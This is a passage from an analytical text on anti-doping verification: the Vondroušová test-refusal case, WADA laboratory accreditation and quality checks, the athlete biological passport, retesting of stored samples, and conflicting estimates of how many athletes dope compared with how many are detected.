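Markéta Vondroušová, the Czech tennis player who won Wimbledon in 2023, was alone at home in Prague when a tester rang at about 8 p.m. on 3 December 2025. Her daily testing slot was at 7 a.m., but the tester's instructions allowed a test outside it. Vondroušová said over the intercom that she needed to call her agent. Neither she nor her agent knew that players could be tested outside the slot. She then came downstairs with her dog, signed a form recording her refusal and walked away.

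The tester carried an identity card and had a picture of her letter of authority on a tablet, but showed neither. She had looked up photographs of Vondroušová online and did not ask for her identification. Vondroušová argued that these omissions breached the standard, so the tester had never properly notified her. She also wanted the tribunal to extend the second stage of the burden rule to her case, so that the ITIA would have to prove that the breaches had not caused her refusal. She said that an acute stress reaction had impaired her judgement, and cited online threats and the 2016 attack on another Czech player, Petra Kvitová, by a man who had pretended to be a utility worker.

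The ITIA replied that notification was complete once an authorised tester had told her to give a sample. The other steps had not followed because she had refused to take part. Testers had notified her at least 83 times before, and she could have given a sample under protest.

The tribunal ruled for the ITIA and banned Vondroušová for four years from 22 June 2026, publishing its reasons in July. It preferred the tester's account and held that the burden rule covers only the situations it lists, which do not include refusals. Vondroušová's Instagram post that evening also counted against her, because she complained about a test outside her slot and called the visitor "a tester" without questioning the visitor's identity. The tribunal accepted that she had been anxious but found that she could still have given a sample.

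The evidence about Vondroušová's motive is convincing. The tribunal was generous to the tester in accepting that Vondroušová's sudden appearance at the door had prevented her usual practice of showing her documents, since the tester had time to fill in a form and invite comments on it. The form was also out of date and listed a possible ban of two years, whereas Vondroušová received four.

Testers found no banned substance in samples she gave four days after the refusal and in May 2026. Some drugs disappear within a couple of days, so these results are weak evidence that she was clean on 3 December. That is also why refusing a test carries the same standard four-year ban as testing positive for steroids. If refusal carried a ban of only two years, any athlete who expected to test positive would have a reason to refuse.

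From 2027, testers must record intercom contact separately from in-person notification and show their documents when they meet the athlete face to face. Vondroušová has appealed, and CAS will hear her case in Lausanne on 12 February 2027, according to Kommersant's *CAS рассмотрит апелляцию чемпионки Wimbledon-2023 Вондроушовой на отстранение* (2026).

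## Laboratories, biological passports and stored samples

A sealed bottle protects a sample only until a laboratory opens it. The analyst can then miss a drug, report one that is not there or hide a positive result. Rivals cannot repeat the test themselves, so they have to trust the laboratory. WADA has accredited about 30 laboratories, according to Newsday, and agencies must send their samples to one of them.

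### How a laboratory gets accredited

WADA explains that every laboratory needs two accreditations. For the first, a national accreditation body independent of WADA checks the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds. The second comes from WADA and covers the special demands of doping cases. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) sets out those demands from 1 January 2027, when it replaces the 2021 edition.

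Under the 2027 standard, a laboratory can apply for accreditation only if its country has ratified the UNESCO treaty, has paid its contribution to WADA and has a national agency that complies with the Code. Testing bodies must promise the laboratory at least 3,000 samples a year between them. The laboratory then analyses at least ten samples whose contents only WADA knows, followed by at least 15 more over about a year. In a final test, it analyses another 15 or more and must report the results within seven days. WADA also inspects the premises. The process can take up to six years. In its first year after accreditation, the laboratory needs a second opinion from another laboratory before it reports an adverse analytical finding.

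WADA accredits laboratories for one year at a time. Its *Accredited Laboratory* certificate for Seibersdorf Labor, an Austrian company, runs from 1 January to 31 December 2026.

### Samples that test the laboratory

After accrediting laboratories, WADA keeps checking them by sending them samples whose contents it knows. In a blind test, the laboratory knows that the sample comes from WADA but not what it contains. In a double-blind test, an anti-doping agency slips the sample in among those of real athletes, so the laboratory does not know that it is being tested. Meija and Barroso (2023), in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*, put the usual yearly numbers at 15 blind samples, five double-blind samples and two or three training samples.

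Double-blind samples are the better test of everyday work, because a laboratory that knows a sample is a test can give it to its best analyst. But with only five a year, a laboratory that misses 10% of the drugs it should find has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of missing at least one, even if all five samples contain a drug. WADA's expert group recommends a suspension, or a restriction on what the laboratory may analyse, if it misses three drugs in a year's test samples, each for a different reason. Even if all 20 blind and double-blind samples contain a drug, a laboratory with a 10% miss rate would miss three or more in only about a third of years.

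WADA is stricter about false positives than about missed drugs. Two false positives in test samples within a year have the same consequence as three missed drugs, and a laboratory must immediately stop the affected analyses if its false positive has harmed an athlete. This protects innocent athletes, but it also gives laboratories a reason to report uncertain results as negative.

Laboratories have complained about the scoring. The World Association of Anti-Doping Scientists (2019) asked for fundamental changes to make decisions about suspension more consistent, transparent and fair. Meija, of Canada's National Research Council, and Barroso, of WADA, found that the scoring allowed for too much error. In the first round of 2023, laboratories reported 1,350 measurements, and none was three or more standard deviations from the expected value. If the scoring had matched the laboratories' real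 errors, and those errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of the measurements, or three or four, should have been that far off. A new model separates a laboratory's consistent bias from its random errors. For one steroid, it detected significant bias in four laboratories, only two of which the older method had flagged. Meija, Possolo and colleagues (2024) later made the case for the new approach in a journal article.

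Athletes cannot check how well the laboratory that analysed their sample has done in these tests, because the 2027 standard protects laboratories from third-party demands for their scores. The standard also excuses laboratories from handing over a method's validation data if the method is within their ISO accreditation. WADA reasons that it and the accreditation body already review this material. These rules spare laboratories from defending their whole history in every case, but an athlete who suspects that a laboratory is weak has to rely on WADA's assurance of its quality.

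The scheme also measures competence rather than honesty. A laboratory can report every sample in the scheme correctly and still hide the positives of athletes it wants to protect, if somebody tells it which bottles are theirs. The Moscow laboratory did this while accredited by WADA.

### Losing accreditation

WADA can restrict a single method, suspend the whole laboratory or revoke its accreditation. The laboratory can appeal to CAS within 21 days.

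In September 2017 WADA provisionally suspended the Paris laboratory, which belonged to the French national agency. According to *Le laboratoire antidopage français de Châtenay-Malabry suspendu* (2017), samples from bodybuilders who had taken large amounts of steroids had contaminated other samples. IWF's *WADA provisionally suspends accreditation of Paris Laboratory* (2017) shows that the laboratory had reported the problem itself. It had analysed about 13,500 samples the year before and was the only such laboratory in France. Associated Press' *World doping watchdog shuts down Rio Olympic laboratory* reported that WADA had also suspended the laboratory in Rio de Janeiro weeks before the 2016 Olympics.

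The laboratory in Bloemfontein, South Africa, lost its accreditation in stages. WADA first restricted its use of a test that distinguishes synthetic steroids from natural ones by their carbon isotopes. According to SwimSwam's *WADA Revokes Accreditation For Africa's Only Testing Lab*, a six-month suspension followed in March 2024. WADA extended it to a year and then revoked the accreditation. African samples now have to go to laboratories in countries such as Qatar, India or Spain. Newsday noted that long journeys from remote training centres raise the risk that samples will degrade. Closing a poor laboratory can therefore worsen testing in its region for some time, which makes it harder for WADA to be strict.

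Laboratories have sometimes been penalised for another organisation's failings. In March 2016 WADA declared Spain's national anti-doping agency non-compliant, and in June it suspended the Madrid laboratory as a result (WADA 2016). Under the more flexible 2027 standard, a laboratory that receives too few samples because an agency is non-compliant may keep its accreditation while WADA checks that its staff stay in practice.

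### Who owns and pays for a laboratory

Universities, hospitals, companies and public institutions host the laboratories, which WADA does not own. The agencies that send samples pay for the analysis. Agencies, sports bodies and governments may also give the laboratories grants.

Under the 2027 standard, a laboratory must be administratively independent, which means it may not be run by, or connected to, an anti-doping agency, a sports organisation, a sports ministry or any government body responsible for sporting performance. It must also be operationally independent, with control of its own budget, staff, equipment, research, analysis and reporting. The French national agency owned a laboratory in 2017, which these rules would forbid. A public university may still own one, even if the state funds most of its work.

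An agency can still influence a laboratory through the money it pays for testing. Laboratories that analyse fewer than 3,000 samples a year risk suspension. If a laboratory handles 3,500 samples and 2,000 of them come from its own country's agency, the agency could endanger the laboratory's accreditation by sending those samples elsewhere. The standard forbids interference with results, but it does not limit how much of a laboratory's business may come from one customer. Rules on ownership also can do little against a government willing to threaten the laboratory's staff.

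### From screening to the B bottle

The laboratory first screens a small portion of urine from the A bottle for many substances at once. For most drugs, it separates the urine into its components by chromatography and identifies them by mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of molecules and their fragments. A suspicious screening result does not yet count against the athlete.

The analysts then check that the number on the A bottle matches the laboratory's internal code, take a fresh portion from the bottle and test it for the suspected drug. The confirmation method must be at least as selective as the screening method. Where possible, they also prepare the sample differently, so that the same interference does not affect both tests. Two qualified scientists review the result independently before the laboratory reports an adverse analytical finding. Laboratories should normally report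 within 20 days of receiving a sample.

Some drugs have a threshold, because the body produces them naturally or because athletes may use a limited amount. For these, the laboratory usually averages three measurements and reports a positive only if the average exceeds a "decision limit". This limit is far enough above the threshold that the laboratory can be at least 95% confident the true value exceeds the threshold. A result between the threshold and the limit counts as negative, but the laboratory recommends that the agency consider testing the athlete again.

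The same laboratory normally analyses the B bottle, as in the Mokrov case. For drugs that the body does not produce, the second analysis only has to find the substance again, in any concentration. If it does not find it, the whole result becomes negative, and the laboratory must investigate why the two bottles differed. The drug may have broken down in storage.

The B analysis gives little protection against a faulty method, because the same laboratory can make the same mistake twice. A second laboratory would be a stronger check, but WADA allows one only in exceptional circumstances. WADA also forbids laboratories to give expert testimony directly to athletes or their lawyers.

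### When a trace is too small to count

Instruments can now detect traces so small that a positive result may come from food or medicine. Laboratories often cannot tell from the concentration alone whether an athlete took a drug deliberately. If the amount of a drug in the urine halves every 12 hours, a deliberate dose that starts at 1,000 units falls to about one unit after five days. A contaminated meal could produce the same amount on the first day.

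WADA deals with part of this problem by setting minimum reporting levels for some substances, below which laboratories do not report a positive. This protects athletes who ate contaminated food, but it also lets dopers test clean sooner. Raising the limit from one unit to eight in this example shortens the detection window by three half-lives, or a day and a half. A ten-day window becomes eight and a half days, and the chance that six random tests in a year catch a single dose drops from 15% to 13%. That loss may be acceptable if contamination is common, but for a drug that clears within two days, the same change would remove most of the window.

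When a laboratory detects certain veterinary drugs that farmers use to make livestock grow, it can report an "atypical finding". The agency then investigates whether contaminated meat explains the finding before deciding whether to treat it as a positive. Chinese authorities also attributed the positive tests of 23 swimmers in 2021 to contamination.

WADA is still adjusting these rules and has announced new instructions, in force since 1 January 2026, for analysing and reporting clomifene, a fertility drug that can raise testosterone in men (WADA, 2025). The 2027 standard favours athletes when limits change, because a higher limit applies as soon as WADA publishes it and a lower one cannot turn an older sample into a positive.

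### A record of the athlete's own blood

Some doping leaves no foreign substance to find. Athletes can store some of their own blood, wait for their bodies to replace it and put the stored blood back before a race. The extra red cells carry more oxygen to the muscles.

The biological passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, looks for the effects of doping instead. Its blood module tracks haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells. A steroid module tracks testosterone and related substances, and a newer endocrine module tracks markers of growth hormone.

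A single limit for everyone would work badly because people differ so much: a haemoglobin level of 160 grams per litre is normal for one man but would be suspicious in another. Pierre-Edouard Sottas and colleagues therefore developed a Bayesian model that starts with what is known about athletes in general and revises it with each result from the individual.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let M be the average in the population, B the standard deviation between athletes and W the standard deviation of one athlete's results over time. After n tests whose results add up to S, the best estimate of the athlete's own average is

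m = (M/B² + S/W²) / (1/B² + n/W²).

The range that should contain 99% of the next results, if nothing has changed, is

m ± 2.58 × √(W² + 1/(1/B² + n/W²)).

The last fraction is the remaining uncertainty about the athlete's true average. It shrinks with every test, while W², the athlete's natural variation, stays.

Suppose that M is 150 g/L, B is 8 and W is 5, and that the athlete's results average 142.

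| Earlier results | Range for the next result (g/L) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 126 to 174 |
| 1 | 127 to 161 |
| 2 | 128 to 159 |
| 5 | 129 to 157 |
| 10 | 129 to 156 |

A result of 160 would pass at the first or second test but be flagged at the third. The range narrows mostly over the early tests, and after about five, the athlete's natural variation accounts for nearly all of its remaining width.

The model is weak when an athlete dopes before the first test and never stops, because the doped values become the baseline and a clean result may look abnormal. Careful athletes can also keep each increase small enough to stay within their limits.

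WADA's actual software uses more elaborate statistics, and outside researchers have not always had access to it. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* therefore relied on an imitation that its researchers built in Excel. The imitation used a 99.7% range and moved from population values to the cyclist's own over the first four results. Independent scientists should be able to test a verifier's actual model if it can end careers.

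### The OFF-score

Blood doping changes haemoglobin and reticulocytes (young red cells) in a characteristic order. EPO makes the body produce more reticulocytes, so their percentage rises first and haemoglobin follows. When the athlete stops taking EPO, the body responds to the excess of red cells by slowing production, which leaves few reticulocytes while haemoglobin is still high.

The OFF-score combines the two values to pick up this second phase. As *Altitude and Erythropoietin* gives it, the formula is

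OFF-score = haemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage).

An athlete with haemoglobin of 150 g/L and 1.0% reticulocytes scores 150 − 60 × √1.0, or 90. If haemoglobin rises to 165 g/L and reticulocytes fall to 0.4%, the score is 165 − 60 × √0.4, or about 127. The rise in haemoglobin accounts for 15 of the 37 extra points, and the fall in reticulocytes for the other 22.

Unusually low scores can be suspicious as well. An athlete who is still taking EPO might have haemoglobin of 155 and 2.0% reticulocytes, for a score of about 70. Withdrawing blood for later use also causes the body to make new cells.

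The score makes it harder to hide doping by drinking water or taking a saline infusion. Dilution lowers haemoglobin but does not change the percentage of red cells that are young. If the athlete with a score of 127 dilutes their haemoglobin from 165 to 155, the score falls only to 117.

### False alarms

According to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, a haemoglobin value or OFF-score outside the athlete's 99% range triggers a flag, as does a sequence of two to five results outside the 99.9% range.

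One clean result in 100 falls outside a 99% range. If 10,000 clean athletes each take one test, about 100 get a flag for haemoglobin alone. If each takes ten tests, the chance that a given athlete gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, so about 960 athletes get flagged.

The share of flags that are false depends on how many athletes dope. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 do, and a round of tests correctly flags 30% of them, or 60. The tests also flag 1% of the 9,800 clean athletes, or 98, so 62% of all flags are false. Widening the range to 99.9% would reduce the false flags to about ten but would also miss more dopers.

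An unusual result can have many innocent causes. Training at altitude stimulates red cell production, heavy training changes plasma volume, and illness or blood loss can lower haemoglobin. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of these influences, nevertheless found the individual limits fairly robust.

### Three experts and no name

A flag therefore starts a review and is not itself a violation. A specialist unit that manages passports sends the profile to an expert, under a code instead of the athlete's name. If that expert thinks doping is likely, two more examine it, and the case goes forward only if all three agree. They then review a fuller file, which includes records of how testers transported the blood and how the laboratory analysed it. The athlete can explain the values, and the experts consider the explanation before the agency brings any charge.

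The experts can use information that the model lacks, such as whether the athlete had been at altitude and whether haemoglobin peaked just before an important race. Anonymity makes it harder for them to favour a compatriot, although an expert who follows the sport might recognise an athlete from a competition schedule.

Requiring three experts to agree can remove nearly all false alarms, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly suspect doping in 10% of the 98 clean profiles above. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly suspect the same profile in 98 × 0.1³ cases, or about 0.1 on average. If they share a mistaken belief, such as one about the effects of altitude, all three could flag the same nearly ten profiles. Experts who trained in the same small field and look at the same data will be somewhere in between.

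*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* defends an athlete who was banned after such a review. The passport contained 43 valid samples from 2014 to 2022. Two haemoglobin values and two reticulocyte values were outside the athlete's individual limits, and one of the haemoglobin values came after a legal blood donation. The athlete also carries a variant of PIEZO1, a gene that affects red blood cells, but nobody has established what the variant does.

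The numbers of outliers prove little, because with 43 tests and a 99% range, a clean athlete has a 35% chance of at least one outlier on a given marker and a 7% chance of two or more. The paper's other main argument, that none of the values was outside the normal range for the population, is weaker, because the passport exists to find suspicious changes within that range. The case therefore depends on whether the timing and pattern of the values fitted doping. That is a matter of judgement, so a passport case will always be harder to explain to a sceptical public than a positive test for a steroid.

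Passports are easier to defend when agencies use them to choose whom to test. In *CERA Detection and Stability in Blood Versus Urine*, published in 2025, researchers studying a long-acting form of EPO used passport flags to choose samples for direct EPO tests, which cost too much to run on everyone. If the direct test finds the drug, the case against the athlete no longer depends on statistics. Since January 2026, new WADA rules have also covered a direct test that detects transfusions of another person's blood by the markers on the surface of red cells. An athlete's own stored blood has the same markers as the blood already in their body, so the passport remains the main defence against transfusions of it.

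### Keeping samples for ten years

A negative result can mean that the athlete was clean or that the laboratory did not yet know what to look for. Agencies can therefore keep samples for up to ten years after collection and have laboratories reanalyse them with better methods. A retest can establish a violation only for drugs that were already banned when the athlete gave the sample.

Laboratories must keep negative urine samples frozen for three months, and may then throw them away unless WADA or the responsible agency asks for longer storage. The agency normally pays for the extra storage. For a retest, the laboratory can use the A bottle or, in front of a witness, divide the contents of the B bottle into a new A sample and a resealed new B sample. Laboratories may also keep the raw data from the first analysis and search them for newly discovered traces without using up any urine.

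Retests in effect lengthen the detection window of past tests. If a new method extends the window from 10 days to 30, the chance of catching a single dose rises from 15% to 40% if the agency has kept all six of a year's samples, or to 29% if it has kept only three. An athlete deciding whether to dope today therefore has to consider detection methods that have not been developed yet.

Before the 2016 Olympics in Rio, the IOC retested stored samples from Beijing 2008 and London 2012, concentrating on medallists and on athletes who might compete in Rio. By July 2016 it had retested 1,243 samples and found banned substances in samples from 98 athletes, 60 who had competed in Beijing and 38 in London. Many had taken the steroids stanozolol or turinabol, which could now be detected because laboratories had learned to look for breakdown products that stay in the body much longer than those they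 had originally searched for. The retesting of London samples continued under the ITA until 2022 and led to 73 violations and the loss of 31 medals.

The 98 athletes correspond to about 8% of the retested samples, but the IOC chose these samples deliberately, so the percentage cannot be used to estimate how common doping was at either Games. The retests show that the original tests missed dozens of athletes whose urine contained steroids.

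Late detection deters less than a prompt ban, because an athlete may have retired and spent the prize money by the time of a retest. It also cannot give rivals back the years they went without a medal. The American high jumper Chaunté Lowe finished sixth in Beijing and moved up to bronze eight years later, after three of the women ahead of her failed retests and were disqualified.

Long storage also gives anyone with access to the freezer more time to tamper with or destroy samples. WADA can take samples from a laboratory during an investigation or a performance check and send them elsewhere for analysis. It has to inform the laboratory and the agency that collected them, but can do so after taking possession.

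## How much doping the system detects

Retests of stored samples catch some dopers whom the original tests missed, but they do not show how many athletes doped in total. Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and reported a banned substance in 0.80% of them, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Most independent estimates of the share of athletes who dope are far higher, and one reached 57%.

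### What the positive rate can show

The share of tests that come back positive can fall even if doping does not. It fell from 1.42% in 2018 (WADA, 2020) to 0.97% in 2019 and 0.67% in 2020 (WADA, *2021 Anti-Doping Testing Figures*, 2023). The pandemic nearly halved testing in 2020, but more than half of the drop in the positive rate came before it. Athletes may have doped less, switched to drugs that clear the body faster or got better at guessing when testers would come. Agencies may also have tested different people.

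Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that 260 of 7,113 Indian samples were positive in 2024, against 43 of 24,214 Chinese samples. The Indian rate is about 20 times as high. India could have much more doping, or its agency could be better at choosing whom to test.

The share of athletes who test positive can also be higher than the share of samples, because many athletes are tested more than once. The ITA collected more than 44,400 samples from about 17,200 athletes in 2024, or about 2.6 per athlete. If that ratio held everywhere and every positive came from a different athlete, 0.80% of samples would correspond to about 2% of athletes. Not every positive leads to a sanction. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that agencies sanction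 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes a year. The estimate seems to count each sample as one athlete, so the real share is probably somewhat higher.

### A survey that lets athletes admit doping

Athletes have good reasons to lie about doping, even in an anonymous survey. In 2011 WADA paid for a survey designed to make honesty safer. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, describe how it worked at the athletics World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Each athlete took a tablet computer and thought of somebody whose date of birth they knew, without naming the person. What came next depended on that date:

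- If it fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether the person was born in the first half of the year.
- If it fell between the 11th and the 31st, the athlete answered whether, during the past year, they had deliberately broken the doping rules by taking a banned drug or using a banned method.

The researchers saw a yes or a no, but not which question the athlete had answered. A yes could be the answer to a question unrelated to doping, such as whether the athlete's mother was born in March.

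They could still estimate the total for the group. If Y is the share of athletes who say yes and q is the chance of getting the doping question, the share who admit doping is

D = (Y − 0.5 × (1 − q)) / q.

Here q is 0.671, because about two-thirds of dates fall after the 10th. Out of 1,000 athletes, about 329 get the birthday question, and half of them, or 165, say yes. If 457 say yes in all, the other 292 must come from the 671 who got the doping question, so about 44% of that group said yes.

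This protection has limits. If 44% of athletes dope, someone who says yes has about an 80% chance of being a doper. That doesn't prove that any individual doped, but a nervous athlete might still prefer to say no. The researchers therefore also left out questions about age, gender and country.

In Daegu, 1,203 of the 1,290 athletes approached took part, and in Doha 965 of 1,030 did. The estimated share who had doped in the past year was 43.6% in Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4–47.9%) and 57.1% in Doha (52.4–61.8%). Drug tests at the same events caught 2 of 440 athletes in Daegu and 24 of 670 in Doha.

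Dopers who lied, or who switched to the birthday question, would have made these estimates too low. Athletes who rushed could have made them too high, because everyone had to tap "yes" twice to start the survey and some may have kept tapping it. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% or more of respondents, the estimates fell to 30–31% in Daegu and 45–49% in Doha, which they treat as lower bounds. They also used the method to ask athletes in Doha about vitamins and other supplements, and estimated that 70% used them, in line with earlier research on elite athletes.

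Nearly six years passed between the survey and its publication, while WADA, the athletics federation and the researchers negotiated over who had the authority to publish it. The researchers state that neither organisation restricted their analysis, but both organisations had a stake in the result and a say in when it was published.

### The case for lower numbers

The athletes in Daegu also answered the doping question in a second format, as did a separate group in Doha. They read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the researchers could estimate how common doping was from the totals. A total of 5 would have revealed that an athlete had doped, so "0" and "5" shared a button.

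*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) used these answers to estimate that 21.2% had doped in Daegu (9.7–32.7%) and 10.6% in Doha (1.8–19.4%). Petróczi had also worked on the first study.

Their main worry is that many athletes do not follow complicated instructions. If everyone had followed them, one in 16 would have pressed the "0 or 5" button, whether or not they had doped. In Daegu about one in eight pressed it. The model that best fitted the Daegu answers implied that 32% of the athletes had not followed the instructions.

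Careless answers can distort the yes-or-no format too, because random answers pull its estimate towards 50%. If 20% of athletes doped and 32% answered at random, the survey would show 0.68 × 20% + 0.32 × 50%, or about 30%. That matches the lower bound for Daegu, although that bound already excludes the fastest respondents, who were probably the most careless. Random answers explain much less of the 43.6% estimate, because even if 32% of athletes answered at random, the true figure would be about 41%, and random answers cannot raise an estimate above 50%.

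Petróczi and colleagues also cite a later study by James and colleagues in which the same people answered in both formats. The yes-or-no format gave 55.4% and the counting format 12.8%, so the gap seems to come largely from the format.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the counting format was the one at fault. It gave an estimate of 8.6% for supplement use in Doha, while other research suggests about 70%. Athletes had to keep the count in their heads, and some may have lost track. A model that allows for such mistakes uses the same answers to estimate doping at 36.7% in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha. It fits the Doha answers better than the model in *Hidden figures* does, but it fits the Daegu answers worse.

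The supplement result makes the 10.6% for Doha very hard to accept. Petróczi and colleagues had also set aside the model that best fitted the Doha answers, because it implied that nobody there had doped. But a flaw in the counting format does not prove that the yes-or-no format was right, and any figure from about 20% to 45% seems plausible for Daegu. Even 9.7%, the bottom of the lower estimate's interval, is about 20 times the share of athletes who tested positive in Daegu.

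Newer work suggests lower averages across a wider range of athletes. Sagoe and colleagues pooled 34 studies that used indirect questions of this kind, with 46,052 participants. They estimate that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport studies doped in the past year (8.9–21.1%) and 22.6% at some point in their lives (14.3–33.1%). These athletes include schoolboys and students, and most of the studies come from Europe, so the averages may not apply to a world championship. In studies that measured non-compliance, it averaged 29%.

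In *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026) found that most prevalence estimates fall between 0 and 20%, and they advise agencies to treat these as "bounded indicators" instead of definite rates. They found no case of a wholly independent team re-analysing another team's data, and the dispute over the 2011 figures is largely among the people who produced them.

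### What the blood values suggest

Researchers can use blood samples to estimate doping without relying on athletes to tell the truth. Sottas and colleagues (2011) estimated that, on average, about 14% of elite track and field athletes were blood doping. Estimates varied widely by country, and for the men of one country they ranged from 54% to 99%, according to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*.

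Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, applied the same approach to the World Championships of 2011 in Daegu and 2013 in Moscow, where every athlete gave blood. They combined seven blood measurements into one score per athlete. They then compared the distribution curve of a group's scores with two simulated curves, one for clean athletes and one for athletes taking small doses of EPO. If the group's curve lies 18% of the way from the clean curve to the doped one, the estimate is that 18% of the group doped, and reaching it doesn't require deciding which athletes did.

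The researchers had 1,808 samples from Daegu in 2011 and 1,875 from Moscow in 2013. They estimated that 18% of the 569 endurance athletes in Daegu (14–22%) and 15% of the 653 in Moscow (12–19%) had used blood doping.

These figures depend on assumptions as well. Training at altitude changes the blood. The researchers had no altitude records for Daegu, so they assumed that half of the endurance athletes had recently been above 1,000 metres. The federation had also announced the blood tests in advance. The Moscow laboratory, which was hiding positive tests in those years, analysed the 2013 samples.

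### Why the figures are so far apart

| Measure | What it counts | Period covered | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests, 2023 | Samples with a banned substance | Usually days or weeks | Everyone tested | 0.80% |
| 2011 survey, yes-or-no format | Admitted, deliberate doping | 12 months | Athletes in Daegu; Doha | 43.6%; 57.1% |
| 2011 survey, counting format | Admitted, deliberate doping | 12 months | Athletes in Daegu; Doha | 21.2%; 10.6% |
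| Blood values | Blood doping only | Roughly the preceding weeks | Endurance athletes, 2011; 2013 | 18%; 15% |
| Pooled surveys, 2026 | Admitted doping | Up to 12 months | Competitive athletes, several sports | 14.1% |

The length of time a drug stays detectable matters most. Suppose that 20% of athletes each take one dose a year of a drug that stays detectable for 10 days. A test on a random day has a 10/365, or 2.7%, chance of catching such an athlete, so only about 0.5% of all samples will be positive, which is the rate in Daegu. A positive rate below 1% is therefore compatible with a prevalence of 20% or more.

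The populations and definitions also differ. A sprinter on steroids counts in the surveys but not in the blood estimate for endurance athletes. An athlete who ate contaminated meat may test positive but would truthfully deny knowingly doping.

### Detecting and deterring

If 14% of athletes dope in a given year and agencies catch between 0.6% and 2% of all athletes, a doper's chance of getting caught that year is roughly 4% to 14%. If 44% dope, it is below 5%. These plausible detection rates are lower than the rates at which doping stopped being worthwhile, which were 20% in the earlier example and about 82% for the Tour de France rider.

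If athletes cared only about prizes and penalties, we would expect nearly all of them to dope, but most estimates suggest that most do not. Some worry about their health or think cheating is wrong, and some probably overestimate the risk of getting caught. That risk also adds up over a career, though so do the winnings. An athlete with a 5% chance of getting caught each year has a 40% chance over ten years, not counting any retests.

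A low detection rate is also a poor measure of how much doping the tests prevent. Suppose 400 of 1,000 athletes would dope if there were no tests. The tests deter 250 of them, and the agency catches 7 of the remaining 150. It has then detected about 5% of the dopers and prevented more than 60% of the doping. If only 150 athletes had ever been tempted and the tests had deterred nobody, the agency would report the same seven cases. To tell these situations apart, the agency would need to measure the prevalence of doping repeatedly and see how it changes when testing changes.

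*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no more doping in the sports that USADA rates as high-risk, where it tests athletes most, than in other sports. Heavier testing may have reduced doping in those sports to the level of the others, or the ratings could be wrong.

The biological passport has clearly improved detection. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* credits it with more than 100 sanctions based on athletes' profiles, and with additional positive tests for EPO-type drugs because it helped agencies choose whom to test.

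The passport's deterrent effect is less clear. Athletics adopted it in 2011, and Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping to fall by 2013. Their overall estimate of its prevalence fell from 18% to 15%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Among endurance athletes, the estimate fell from 74% to 9% in one country and from 89% to 25% in another, but rose from zero to 27% in a third. Each figure rests on 16 to 31 athletes, but the two falls are too large to attribute to chance. The passport may have deterred doping in those two countries, or their federations may have acted for other reasons. The athletes may also have switched to methods that disturb the blood less.

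### The athletes nobody tests

Tests deter only athletes who expect to face them. Komarova reported in *A Grand Doping Scandal is Brewing Ahead of the 2026 Olympics* on an anonymous survey in which 49.2% of athletes had no out-of-competition tests between September 2024 and September 2025. Just over a third had given no sample at competitions either, and 4.4% had given six to ten samples.

The survey is weak evidence. Komarova's article does not report who carried it out, how many athletes answered or how the organisers chose them. It quotes a Swedish biathlete and a Norwegian skier, so the respondents may have come mainly from winter sports. Athletes annoyed by a lack of testing may also have been more likely to respond.

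The result is still believable for a broad group of athletes. The ITA (2025) reports that it took 54.6% of its 2024 samples out of competition. This is roughly 24,000 samples, or 1.4 for each athlete it tested in or out of competition. Some of these athletes gave several out-of-competition samples, so many others must have given none. The result would be much more worrying if the respondents belonged to registered testing pools, where agencies must plan at least three out-of-competition tests per athlete each year.

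An average detection rate can hide differences between athletes. If half of the athletes get six random tests a year and the rest get none, the chance of catching a single dose with a 10-day detection window is about 15% for the tested half and zero for the others, which averages to about 8%. Athletes know how often they have been tested, so those in the untested half can guess that they are unlikely to be caught.

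### "No violation found" and "compliant"

WADA's president, Witold Bańka, told delegates in November 2026 that "doping-free sports does not exist" (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). An agency can report that it looked for doping and found none, but it can't certify that an athlete is clean. How strongly a negative finding suggests that an athlete is clean depends on how thoroughly the agency looked.

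Suppose that a share D of athletes dope and that a year of testing catches each doper with probability p. If there are no false positives, the share of dopers among athletes with a clean record is

D × (1 − p) / (1 − D × p).

| Chance of catching a doper | Dopers among athletes with a clean record, if 14% dope | If 44% dope |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no tests) | 14% | 44% |
| 15% | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 8% | 28% |
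| 90% | 2% | 7% |

The 15% row matches the earlier example of six random tests a year. A clean record after such a year lowers the probability that the athlete doped only from 14% to 12%, which gives rivals little reassurance. At 90% detection, a clean record would lower it to about 2%.

An agency that calls an athlete "compliant" is making a claim about what the athlete did, when it knows only what it saw. An honest verifier would instead report "no violation found" and add how many tests it carried out, whether they were unannounced, which drugs the laboratory looked for and how likely the tests were to catch a realistic pattern of doping. Without those details, an athlete who passed 25 surprise tests has the same record as one whom nobody tested all year.

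## How the Russian state corrupted testing from inside

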